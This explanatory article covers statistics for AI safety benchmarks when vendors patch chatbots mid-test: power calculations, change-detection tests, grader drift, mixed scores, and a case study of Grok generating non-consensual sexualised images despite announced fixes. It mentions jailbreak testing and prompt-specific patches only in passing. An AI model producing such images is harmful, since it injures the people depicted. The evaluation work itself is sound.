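Suppose a system gives unsafe responses to 20% of the control prompts on the first day, and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 10%. By convention, the evaluator uses enough prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the test's power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

These two conventions together require a difference of about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to keep false alarms at 5%, plus 0.84 to reach 80% power. Kaplan uses the same multiple. If p₁ and p₂ are the unsafe-response rates in the two runs and n is the number of prompts in each, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to the difference and solving for n gives

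n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 prompts per run. The number depends heavily on the size of the change.

| Change in unsafe-response rate | Prompts needed per run |
|---|---|
| 20% to 5% | about 70 |
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 20% to 15% | about 900 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |

The last row is a problem for safety benchmarks because good systems have low rates. A patch that halves a 2% rate matters to users, but a few hundred control prompts are usually too few to detect it. This is another reason to choose borderline prompts, where the rate starts higher. Chen and colleagues would have needed about 200 questions per version to reliably detect GPT-3.5's rise from 2% to 8%, but they had 100. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests were enough to reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

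The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Six paraphrases of one question are not, since a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six paraphrases each and treated them as 30 units, not 180. Sending the same prompts in both runs and comparing the responses pair by pair often reduces the number of prompts required, because the difficulty of each prompt cancels out.

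Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. An evaluator who compares each of 20 later days with the first, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, may have as much as a 64% chance of at least one. Lowering the risk for each comparison to 0.25% keeps the total at or below 5%, but raises the number of prompts in the example from about 200 to about 370 per run. An alternative that uses fewer prompts is to keep the smaller runs and, after a first alarm, run the controls again that same day with more prompts.

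When the controls show no difference, the evaluator should report how large a change the test could have missed. With 50 prompts and a starting rate of 20% unsafe responses, the rate would have to fall to about 3% for the test to have 80% power. The evaluator could therefore find no change even if the rate had halved to 10%.

### Comparing whole responses

Counting unsafe responses discards most of the text. A system may start to word its refusals or harmless answers differently well before its unsafe-response rate changes noticeably. A two-sample test uses these differences to check whether two collections of text could plausibly have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a four-step test of this kind for language models.

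1. Collect several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts, with the usual randomness switched on. Do the same on a later date.
2. Take two responses to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Repeat this for all such pairs.
3. Average the counts for pairs within the earlier sample, pairs within the later sample and pairs with one response from each. The distance between the samples is the sum of the two within-sample averages minus twice the average across samples.
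4. Mix all the responses together, deal them at random into two new groups and compute the distance again. After many repetitions, the share of random groupings with a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value, the probability of seeing such a distance if nothing had changed.

Suppose responses are 50 tokens long. Two responses from the first day match at 12 positions on average, two from the last day at 14, and one from each day at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. For an unchanged system it would be close to zero, because responses from different days would match about as often as responses from the same day. If only 6 of 1,000 random groupings of the responses give a distance of 8 or more, the p-value is about 0.006 and the system has probably changed.

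Gao and colleagues detected reduced precision and hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the training data, they detected the change more than half the time, although code has little to do with encyclopedia articles. An evaluator can therefore detect some new weights with harmless prompts. These prompts never trigger an output filter that acts only on harmful content, so a good control set also includes harmful prompts.

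In summer 2024, the same team tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them produced text that differed from the output of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. At one host, Perplexity, the smallest model's output differed from that of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no provider learned of the results before publication. The audit did not follow hosts over time, but the same test can detect later changes if the reference is the host's own output from an earlier week.

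The result matters for benchmarks because evaluators often test open models through such hosts. However, wording can change without a change in safety. The distances Gao and colleagues measured explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a coding test. A two-sample test works best for flagging a possible change. The evaluator still has to send harmful prompts and grade the responses to find out whether the system became safer.

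Cheaper detection methods appeared soon afterwards. Some APIs report the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible next tokens, and these reveal small changes that may not show in the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested a single token every hour from each of 189 endpoints for more than four months. It identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints but couldn't confirm them independently. Of these, 34 were to open-weight models, whose users might expect the model file to stay the same. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

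Many APIs don't report token probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text of the response. It searches for border inputs, which are prompts where the top candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, so even a slight change to the model can change which one the model returns. The evaluator sends these prompts repeatedly and tracks how often each token appears. The paper tests the method on 131 endpoints and puts its cost at one-thirtieth that of the alternatives. At that price, an evaluator could run it every hour of a test window and learn roughly when a change occurred, but not which layer the vendor had altered.

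All these methods are easiest to use through an API. In a consumer app, an evaluator may have to copy messages by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues did, which limits the controls to a few dozen prompts. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a vendor could keep a model's behaviour stable on a familiar set of prompts while it changes elsewhere, and they suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some private.

### When the grader changes

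A score can also change while the system stays the same, because the grader has changed. Many researchers measured how offensive a model's output was with the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity-rating service that its operator retrains frequently. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used a newer version of the service to re-score all the models in HELM, Stanford's general benchmark collection, and the ranking of widely used models changed. Researchers who had copied older toxicity scores into their own comparisons may therefore have credited a new method with an improvement that came from the grader.

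If a commercial language model does the grading and the evaluator calls it by an alias, the vendor can also replace the grader halfway through the test. Kirgis and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5 as their grader, so a change of grader is a less likely explanation for the reversal. Even when the grader's version is fixed, a stricter filter could block harmful responses before the grader reads them. Evaluators can avoid both problems by running an open model on their own machines.

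A change in a model's response style can make an unchanged grader produce misleading scores. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's answers to programming problems that ran without errors fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed the marks, the June version scored 70%. A safety grader that recognises refusals by set phrases could similarly miss refusals if a vendor reworded its model's standard apology.

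Random grading errors are less of a worry. When Kaplan had his grader score 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in his comparisons, so adding prompts would have improved precision more than a better grader would. He also argues that a grader's constant biases largely cancel out when it scores the same system before and after a change. This holds only if the grader stays constant. If it becomes stricter mid-test, every later score shifts in the same direction, and adding prompts doesn't correct the shift.

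An evaluator who saved the first day's responses can check whether the grader has changed by having it grade them again on the last day. Suppose the grader marked 20% of them unsafe the first time and 14% the second, and marks 10% of the last day's responses unsafe. Of the apparent 10-point improvement, 6 points come from the grader and at most 4 from the system. Reliably detecting a fall from 14% to 10% would take about 1,000 prompts per run, so an evaluator with 200 could not tell whether the system had changed.

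## What a patch during the test does to the score

An evaluator can use control prompts to detect that a system changed on the sixth day of a ten-day test. The responses then come from two versions, and the published rate will average the two sets unless someone separates them. That average can be statistically precise and still be wrong for both the version people used before the patch and the one they use now.

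### A weighted average

Let w be the share of the test prompts that the evaluator sent before the patch. If p₁ is the unsafe-response rate before the patch and p₂ the rate after it, the expected score is

score = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

In an invented example, a chatbot gives unsafe responses to 20% of prompts before a patch and 5% after it. The evaluator has 1,000 prompts, and the patch arrives after the first 600. Those 600 produce 120 unsafe responses and the other 400 produce 20, so the score is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%, which is not the chatbot's rate either before or after the patch.

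The usual 95% interval contains neither of the true rates, 20% and 5%. It is 14% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 1,000), or about 12% to 16%. This calculation accounts for chance in which prompts the evaluator drew and how the chatbot responded, but it assumes a single underlying rate. With 12,000 prompts, the size of the official English test according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the interval would narrow to between 13.4% and 14.6%, putting its ends even farther from both true rates.

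The error depends on which version the reader cares about. The score is too high for the patched chatbot by w × (p₁ − p₂), which is 9 points here, and too low for the original by 6 points. If the vendor patches the system twice, the formula gets a third term.

MLCommons treats any change that affects the path from prompt to response as creating a different system. Under that rule, the 14% figure combines responses from two systems and isn't a valid result for either. But the rule only helps evaluators who know about the change, and they may miss it because a model alias can switch to a new model between prompts.

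### Rankings and grades

Now add a rival whose rate stays at 12% throughout. Suppose also that the reference system in an AILuminate-style grading scheme scores 12%.

| Patched vendor's chatbot | Unsafe responses | Compared with the rival | Multiple of the reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 20% | 8 points worse | 1.67 | Fair |
| Published score | 14% | 2 points worse | 1.17 | Good |
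| After the patch | 5% | 7 points better | 0.42 | Very Good |

The published ranking puts the rival first, which was correct for the first 600 prompts but is wrong on the day of publication. The 2-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so a careful evaluator might call the result a tie, even though the two chatbots were never close. The published grade of "Good" is just as misleading, because the patched chatbot went from "Fair" to "Very Good" without ever performing at that level.

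Which vendor ranks higher also depends on when the patch arrives. The mixed score falls below 12% if the patch arrives before about the 467th prompt. Two evaluators using the same prompts and grader could therefore publish opposite rankings if they started a few days apart.

An evaluator who logs every run can check whether a disturbance like this matters by comparing scores with and without the affected runs. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in business settings, did this for the 10 of its 13,500 runs that vendors' safety filters had cut short. No model's safety rank changed when those runs were removed instead of counted as stops, though so few runs were unlikely to matter much. In the invented example, the same check would remove the first 600 responses from both vendors and reverse the ranking.

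### Grader error is a separate problem

AILuminate publishes an error band for its grades, which covers mistakes by the grader but not changes caused by a patch during the test. *AILuminate* calculates the band's bounds from how often the grader passes an unsafe response and how often it flags a safe one. MLCommons designed the grader to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it flags many safe ones and probably overstates the unsafe-response rate. The band can span several grades and is wider for systems with more unsafe responses.

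Much of this error cancels in the grades because the same grader also marks the reference system. A patch still affects the grade, since it changes one vendor's rate but not the reference system's.

Correcting for grader error doesn't remove the patch's effect either. Suppose the grader flags 4% of safe responses and misses 5% of unsafe ones. It would report about 22% before the patch, 9% after it and 17% overall. An evaluator who knew both error rates exactly could correct the 17% to 14%. A band around the published score might be wide enough to include the true rate before the patch (20%) or after it (5%), but its width would not account for the patch.

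*AILuminate* lists three major sources of uncertainty in its scores: the choice of prompts, grader error and random variation in responses. It covers updates made under an unchanged name separately, in an appendix on threats to the benchmark, and gives periodic re-testing as the remedy. This separation seems right, because an evaluator can estimate the grader's error rates from a sample of human labels but cannot determine w from any number of them.

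### What prompt order can and can't repair

Suppose the 1,000 prompts fall into five categories of 200, and the evaluator finishes one category before starting the next. The patch arrives after the third. The first three categories show 20% unsafe responses and the last two show 5%, although the chatbot handled all five equally well at any given time. A buyer who cares about the fifth category would see a strength that comes only from the order of testing. If the evaluator had run the categories in reverse, the first two would have looked safer instead.

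When a patch targets one category, the total score also depends on the order in which the categories are tested. If the vendor adds a self-harm filter during the test, it has its full effect on the score if the self-harm prompts run last, but none if they run first.

Sending the prompts in random order makes the categories comparable. Each would have about 120 prompts before the patch and 80 after it, and all five would come out near 14%. The overall score would still mix results from before and after the patch, but the difference between the two groups would be a fair estimate of the patch's effect, because both are random samples from the same list. If the categories were sent in sequence, the difference might instead reflect easier prompts later in the test.

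The evaluator can split the log at the patch if every response has a timestamp. Once the vendor announces the patch, or control prompts show when it took effect, the evaluator can report 20% from 600 prompts and 5% from 400, with margins of about 3 and 2 points. This loses some precision, but each figure describes a version of the system that existed.

Interleaving vendors means sending each prompt to all of them within a few minutes, instead of finishing one vendor before starting another. This helps the evaluator distinguish a change at one vendor from a change in the evaluator's own setup. If the grader becomes stricter halfway through, every vendor's score moves. If only one vendor's rate falls while its rival's stays at 12%, the cause is probably at that vendor. The evaluator can also compare the two on the last 400 prompts alone, where their rates are 5% and 12%. Interleaving can't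 prevent a vendor from patching its system, and the patched vendor's combined score will still be 14%.

A response's time stamp doesn't always identify the version that produced it. During a gradual rollout, two prompts sent in the same minute can reach different versions.

### Three changes in thirty days

A study of political judgements provides a well-documented example of a change during a test period. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) used consumer apps to put the same questions to five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The chatbots rated 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, gave their confidence in each rating and added a short comment. Vasilyev shuffled the items every day and queried all the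 chatbots on the same days.

On day 15, Mistral renamed its app's incognito mode "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral had moved the account to a new version of its product, and the responses changed at the same time. The last column of the table shows the results of the mixture formula with w = 14/30.

| Mistral's ratings of presidential actions | Days 1–14 | Days 15–30 | Whole month |
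|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of rating, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 | 3.45 |
| Length of comment, in characters | 30.8 | 89.5 | 62.1 |
| Distance from the average of the other four | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it, and the monthly figure of 3.45 is more than half a point from the average of either period. Vasilyev advises anyone using the data to treat Mistral as two systems.

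The switch also made Mistral's ratings look as if they were drifting gradually. The further apart two days were, the more their ratings differed, from 0.67 points for consecutive days to about 1.0 for days 25 apart. A single sudden change can produce most of such a steady rise, because only 1 of the 29 pairs of consecutive days straddles the switch, while every pair at least 16 days apart does.

An evaluator could not have found w from Mistral's release notes, because the company moved accounts in phases from 14 September. The test account switched on the 27th. Another tester's account might have switched on a different date, giving a different monthly average for the same product.

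The other two changes were temporary. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Claude Opus 5 became more neutral. Its share of zero ratings, otherwise at most 2.5%, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. The share returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the change. Control prompts sent only on the first and last days of the month would have missed it, because the model behaved normally on both days. Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff and wrote longer comments on six days, with a one-day return to normal in between. A single before-and-after split doesn't fit temporary changes like these, but the mixture formula still applies, with w as the share of prompts that reached each version.

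This study is by one researcher and used one wording for each set of items, and nobody knows whether a safety score would have changed as much. Vasilyev picked the five unusual Opus days by looking at the data, which exaggerates the contrast. He therefore also compared all the days before the Opus 5.5 release with all the days from the release onwards, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

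His schedule also confounded item order with the day, because both runs on a given day used the same order and the order changed overnight. Ratings of the actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than within a day. He attributes this mostly to the new order, though he can't fully separate its effect from that of the passing of a day. Shuffling the items separately for each run would have helped. The problem arises because each set of items went into one long prompt, so shuffling them changed the prompt. Benchmarks that open a new conversation for every prompt avoid this.

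### When the test causes the patch

A patch can also be a response to the test, most directly when evaluators tell a vendor what they found. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots, when instructed to, try to persuade a user of something harmful, such as the merits of joining a terrorist group. Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice while the team was designing the test. The 6 May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made such attempts very often on extreme topics, and the team reported this to Google. On 4 August they tested the version Google had released on 17 June, and the attempt rate was about 50 percentage points lower for physical violence and sexual assault of minors.

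Kowal and colleagues credit their own work with part of the improvement in Gemini. They may be right, but the June version was a new release, and Google might have made it safer anyway. Other vendors can't serve as a comparison group, because OpenAI and Anthropic had also received an early version of the paper before GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made almost no attempts on such topics in preliminary tests. The team reported the three Gemini versions separately, so the change didn't contaminate a score.

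Publishing the prompts can have a similar effect. *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports that after one set of attack prompts was released, its success rate against OpenAI's GPT models fell sharply to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. A press enquiry could have the same effect before publication, since a journalist who asks a company to comment on a harmful response will usually have to show the company that response.

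Vendors can also learn from the test traffic, because an online test sends every prompt through their servers. MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data, and it gives vendors only a final grade report that doesn't list the items they failed. A vendor that monitors its traffic can still see a burst of harmful requests and how its system answered them. It might then restrict the evaluator's account, and later scores would reflect protections that other users don't have.

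*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a test that includes the developer's response to jailbreaks. The developer patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A professional tester who finds a jailbreak that works on everything could get through a whole list of harmful requests before the next patch, whereas a real attacker would make a few requests and then spend the rest of the day on other parts of the plan. To correct for this, the developer also runs the patching process during the evaluation whenever a tester has had N requests fulfilled, where N is the most that an attacker could usefully make in a day. The resulting score depends on both the chatbot and how quickly the developer responds. That is sensible to measure, but the score isn't comparable with one for a system that stayed fixed.

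A patch made in response to a test can also make the score misleading, even if the evaluator knows exactly when the patch arrived. A benchmark's prompts stand in for a much larger set of similar requests. If a chatbot fails 20% of a random sample, it probably fails about 20% of the larger set. Once the vendor has seen the failures and fixed them, the sample is no longer typical, because the fixes targeted prompts in the sample. The chatbot might now fail 5% of the tested prompts and 12% of similar untested ones.

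How much a mid-test patch distorts the score depends on which prompts the vendor saw. If it learned only from the first 600, the other 400 are new to it and give a fair estimate for the patched system, provided the order was random. If the evaluator had sent the vendor the full list, none of the 1,000 prompts would give a fair estimate. When prompts share a template, even the last 400 may not, because a fix for one prompt may stop the others without stopping the same request in different words.

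*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh set. The permanent set shows which requests the system now handles differently, even if the score is unchanged, as it could be if a patch fixed 50 prompts and broke 50 others. The fresh set shows whether an improvement extends beyond the requests the vendor has already seen.

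### Choosing what the score should estimate

The 14% score is useful for answering at least one question, but not for some others. Suppose the evaluator sent 100 prompts a day for ten days and the vendor patched the chatbot at the end of day six.

| Question | Suitable design | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How safe was the system when the test began? | Run every prompt in a short window at the start, or keep only the responses from before the patch | 20% |
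| How safe was it at the cutoff date? | Test just before the cutoff, or begin again after the patch with fresh prompts | 5% |
| How safe was it on average for the people who used it? | Test small random samples throughout the period and weight each by usage | 14% over the ten days, if usage was even |

For the third question, w must be the share of use that came before the patch, and the share of prompts is only a proxy for it. Over a 90-day quarter that began on the same day, with even usage and no other changes, the old version was in service for 6 days and the patched one for 84, so the average is 6/90 × 20% + 84/90 × 5%, or 6%. The third question is the hardest of the three to answer well because an outside evaluator rarely knows how usage varied.

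A comparison of vendors with a common cutoff date should use the rate after the patch, since buyers will get the patched system. The rate before the patch is better for judging whether a company released a product before it was safe. Reporting only the later rate gives full credit to a vendor that waited for an outsider to find the problem. Publishing both rates with their dates serves both purposes, and it needs no extra testing if the test order was random and the log has time stamps.

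The evaluator also has to decide which prompts the score represents. In *New Report*, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the larger population of similar questions, and asks evaluators to specify which they mean. An estimate for the larger population needs a wider confidence interval to allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the larger population. After a vendor has patched its system in response to the benchmark's prompts, a wider interval is not enough, and the evaluator needs new prompts to estimate performance on the larger population.

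Security researchers face a similar choice when they test AI agents against software that its makers keep patching. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that live targets keep a test current but lack the controlled conditions that make results comparable across time and agents. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for long-term comparison and adding a live set drawn from recent vulnerabilities. A chatbot evaluator could similarly test both a pinned version, to compare results over time, and the consumer app, to measure what users currently get.

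Shortening the test window makes a score less likely to mix results from before and after a change. Vasilyev found three changes among three providers in 30 days, or about one per provider per month. This rate is rough and includes any change in behaviour, not only patches to safeguards. If changes arrive at random at this rate, a ten-day test of one provider has a 28% chance of including at least one. The chance is 81% for a ten-day test of five providers, but 15% if all five are tested in a single day.

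But a one-day test can fall on an unusual day. A test on 15 September would have measured Opus 5 at the start of an episode that had ended a week later. Several one-day runs spread over a few weeks, each with its own random sample of the prompts, need no more queries than one long run. If the results agree, the evaluator can pool them, and if they don't, each run still has its own date and rate.

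## Re-testing after a vendor says the problem is fixed

Vendors often announce a fix after a test is over. The evaluator's score may then apply to a system that is no longer in service, and no outsider has tested the vendor's claim that the new version fixes the problem.

### The evaluator's options

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts and gets unsafe responses to 20% of them. The vendor sees the draft report and replies that it patched the problem yesterday. The evaluator has five options, some of which can be combined.

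- Keep the old result and add a note with the date of the claimed patch. This costs almost nothing, but readers learn only that the vendor says the system has changed.
- Restart. The evaluator runs the whole benchmark again, ideally with newly drawn prompts, and gets a clean score for the patched system, including for kinds of harm that the patch wasn't meant to affect. A restart is expensive, and the vendor could patch the system again before it finishes.
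- Re-test the same prompts. If the settings and grader also stay the same, a clearly lower rate shows that the system now handles these requests better. It doesn't show what happens when a user words them differently.
- Re-test with fresh variants and through other access points. Fresh variants ask for the same kinds of harmful content in new ways. The other access points might be an app, a website or an API that the patch didn't reach. This option shows how widely the fix applies, but the variants must be about as difficult as the original prompts.
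- Report before and after side by side. This shows both the original fault and the improvement, but it requires a re-test or a restart.

Re-sending only the 200 prompts that failed saves money, but it makes any patch look better than it is, because a chatbot's responses to the same prompt vary. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 prompts get an unsafe response half the time and the other 600 never do. The first run produces about 200 unsafe responses. If the evaluator sends those 200 prompts again to the unchanged chatbot, only about 100 get an unsafe response, and the vendor seems to have fixed half the problem. Sending all 1,000 again would give about 200 unsafe responses, half of them to prompts that passed the first time.

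Before re-testing, the evaluator should ask the vendor when the patch took effect, which layer it changed, and which access points, countries and account types it covers. Without these details, the evaluator may test the app when the patch applies only to the website, as happened repeatedly with Grok.

### Grok's image generator

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X, the social network under the same ownership. During December 2025, users increasingly tagged the account under other people's photographs and asked it to undress the women in them, and it posted the results publicly. People could also make images on Grok's website and in its app.

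X and xAI changed the Grok account in stages. On 9 January 2026, they limited its image generation to paying subscribers, although the standalone app still let people make pictures without subscribing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). By 13 January, the account was censoring its responses to requests for bikini pictures, according to a Telegraph report that day described in Peters's *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* (2026). X announced the change on 14 January in a post describing "technological measures" that stopped the account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. X said it would also block such images in places where they were illegal.

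Several outside groups checked Grok during these weeks. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, sampled outputs that users had already generated. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes its first sample, 20,000 images that Grok's account had generated for about 8,500 users. A Google model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the model's proportions. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) adds a second sample from X and an analysis of 2,000 user conversations with Grok.

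Journalists made their own requests. Peters' colleagues at The Verge tried the app, and *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a single attempt by Euronews. Reuters ran the largest such test, reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, inventing scenarios in which the person hadn't consented. The counts below come from NDTV's syndicated version, *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*.

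| Date | Access point | Change or test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | Account on X | First sample (Bouchaud) | 53% of images show people in minimal attire |
| 9 January | Account on X | Vendor limits images to paying users | |
| 13–14 January | Account on X | Second sample (AI Forensics) | Under 10% |
| 14 January | Account on X | Vendor announces block | |
| 14 January, evening | App, free account | Reporters' requests (Peters) | Revealing images, no count |
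| 14–16 January | Chatbot | Reporters' requests (NDTV) | 45 of 55 fulfilled (82%) |
| 19 January | User conversations with Grok | Sample of content (Desmarais) | Mostly nudity or sexual activity |
| 20 January | Chatbot | One request (Desmarais) | Refused |
| 27–28 January | Chatbot | Reporters' requests (NDTV) | 29 of 43 fulfilled (67%) |

The largest fall, from 53% to under 10%, appeared in a sample that was complete by the day of the announcement. An evaluator who dated the patch from X's post would have counted most or all of that sample as "before" and concluded that the problem had nearly vanished without a fix. The Telegraph's report makes it more likely that the block was already working on the 13th. Accounts also differ on the date of the post, which AI Forensics gives as 15 January. To match test results to a patch, an evaluator needs the hour and the time zone.

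### Fewer requests or more refusals

AI Forensics sampled finished images, so the share that are revealing can fall because Grok refuses more requests for revealing images or because users make fewer of them. In the first sample, 53 of every 100 images were revealing. If the other 47 stay the same, the share falls to about 10% when about 5 revealing images are left, which is about 90% fewer. Grok might have refused 90% of the requests for revealing images. Or such requests might have dropped by 70% after two weeks of bad publicity, with Grok refusing two-thirds of the rest.

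The restriction to paying users complicates this further. Verified users, who pay for their status, requested 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If their tastes matched everyone else's, the restriction would have reduced the number of images without changing the share that were revealing, but nobody measured whether their tastes matched.

The 53% also differs from an unsafe-response rate because the sample contains no refusals. The figure counts any picture of someone in a bikini or underwear, whether or not that person objected. A controlled test fixes the requests in advance and counts both images and refusals, so changes in users' behaviour can't affect the rate.

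AI Forensics could have approximated a refusal rate with public data. Requests to the account were ordinary posts, and Bouchaud had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned it for the first report. At least a quarter of these asked for an image. A researcher could find the requests for revealing pictures from before and after the patch and count how many got one in each period.

Other evidence suggests that X did block most of these requests, although the size of the fix is uncertain. In WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*, Bouchaud reports that the account now rarely generated bikini images of women and that the companies appeared to have "pulled the plug" on the function on X. This fits the censored responses The Telegraph had described.

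### Website and app

X's announcement covered less than some readers may have assumed. The Bloomberg Law headline *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) refers to Grok in general, but X's post was about the Grok account and Grok within X. WIRED reports that an X spokesperson understood the location block to apply to "both its app and website", which could mean X's or Grok's.

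Tests outside X found much weaker protection. WIRED used free accounts on Grok's website in the UK and the US to remove the clothing from two images of men. Bouchaud gave Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, a picture of a person who appeared to be a woman and got back a bikini version. AI Forensics had already found more explicit material on the website than on X, including full nudity. Some users of a pornography forum complained that nothing worked any more, while others still succeeded after a few tries. The difference could reflect a gradual rollout, regional rules or chance.

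The block on X may have worked, but these results show that someone who couldn't get an image there could get it from the same company's website, which is little better for the person in the photograph. A re-test limited to the patched access point would have missed this.

The results from 19 and 20 January conflict, and both are weak evidence about the patch. AI Forensics gives the date it analysed the 2,000 conversations but not the dates users had them, so some may predate the patch. Euronews sent only one prompt, and Grok would refuse one in twenty even if it still fulfilled 95% of such requests. Grok's reply to Euronews also included a claim that users could no longer "reliably generate naked or half-naked images". A chatbot can generate such a claim whether or not it is true, and a week later Reuters got sexualised images from Grok in most cases.

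Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews technology for families, did test again after the change, but its evidence adds little. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers tests from November 2025 to 22 January 2026, although its limitations section describes the results as Grok's behaviour on 16 January. The assessment reports that on 15 January it was "still relatively easy" to make revealing deepfakes with a free account. It gives no counts, and the sentence closely resembles one in Peters' article. The organisation also used media reports to understand the scope of the problem, so this may not be independent confirmation. Its overall rating of "Unacceptable" would probably have been the same even if the image problem had been completely fixed, because the rating also reflects failures in age checks, companion characters and conversations about mental health.

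### The two Reuters batches

Reuters' test is the most informative of the series because the reporters chose the requests and counted the results. Its two batches show how the Grok chatbot behaved at two points after X announced its restrictions. They don't compare Grok before and after the patch, because the first batch began on the day of the announcement, and the reporters tested the chatbot, while the announcement was mainly about Grok's account on X.

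The share of requests that Grok fulfilled fell by 14 points, from 82% to 67%. This is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance alone could explain it. The 95% interval runs from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 32. Reuters would have needed about 140 requests per batch to detect a fall of this size reliably, and even more given that nine people wrote all the requests and some were follow-ups in the same conversation. The second batch may also have used different requests, which could account for some of the change.

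A real fall could still have several causes. Reuters had first asked X and xAI for comment five days before the second batch, so they might have adjusted something in response. Reuters could not determine whether the model, the policy or chance was responsible, and the companies did not answer questions about what they had changed.

The failures to produce an image are also hard to interpret. Grok did not produce the requested image 24 times across the two batches, but Reuters counted only seven messages that described a request as inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no response, showed a generic error or produced pictures of different people. If some of the errors were technical faults, counting them as refusals makes the chatbot look safer than it was. An evaluator should put these outcomes in a separate category and send the request again later.

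The second batch gives clearer evidence of how Grok behaved in late January. Grok fulfilled 29 of the 43 requests, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 81%. Two weeks after the announcement, it was probably still fulfilling more than half of requests like these. Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which produced no images, so refusing them was technically possible.

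In June, an investigation found explicit material still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that after an enquiry from WIRED, which ran the investigation, some of the material became unavailable and X removed some posts. Removing an image protects the person in it from further viewers but doesn't stop the generator from making another. An image still online in June may also date from before January. To judge the safeguards, an evaluator needs newly generated images or reliable creation dates.

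### Fixes that cover only the tested prompts

An item-specific fix stops the tested prompts but leaves close variants working. Engineers can produce one without intending to cheat if they train a filter on a list of reported failures, check that the listed prompts no longer work and release the patch. If the list is short or repetitive, the filter may learn to recognise the prompts' wording rather than the harmful content.

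Before the patch, the invented chatbot gave unsafe responses to 20% of 1,000 prompts. After the patch, it gave unsafe responses to 2% of the same prompts and 15% of 1,000 fresh variants. The vendor can truthfully claim an 18-point improvement on the tested prompts, but only 5 of those points carry over to the variants. The other 13 come from fixes specific to the tested prompts, which don't help users who write their own requests.

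This calculation assumes that the fresh variants are as difficult as the original prompts. If the old version would have failed only 15% of the variants, the patch produced no general improvement, but if it would have failed 25%, the general improvement is 10 percentage points. The evaluator can check by running the variants on the old version if the vendor still offers it under a pinned name. A more dependable method is to write 2,000 prompts at the start, choose 1,000 at random for the first test and keep the rest secret for the re-test. The two sets then have about the same average difficulty, so the evaluator can compare the results even if the old version is no longer available.

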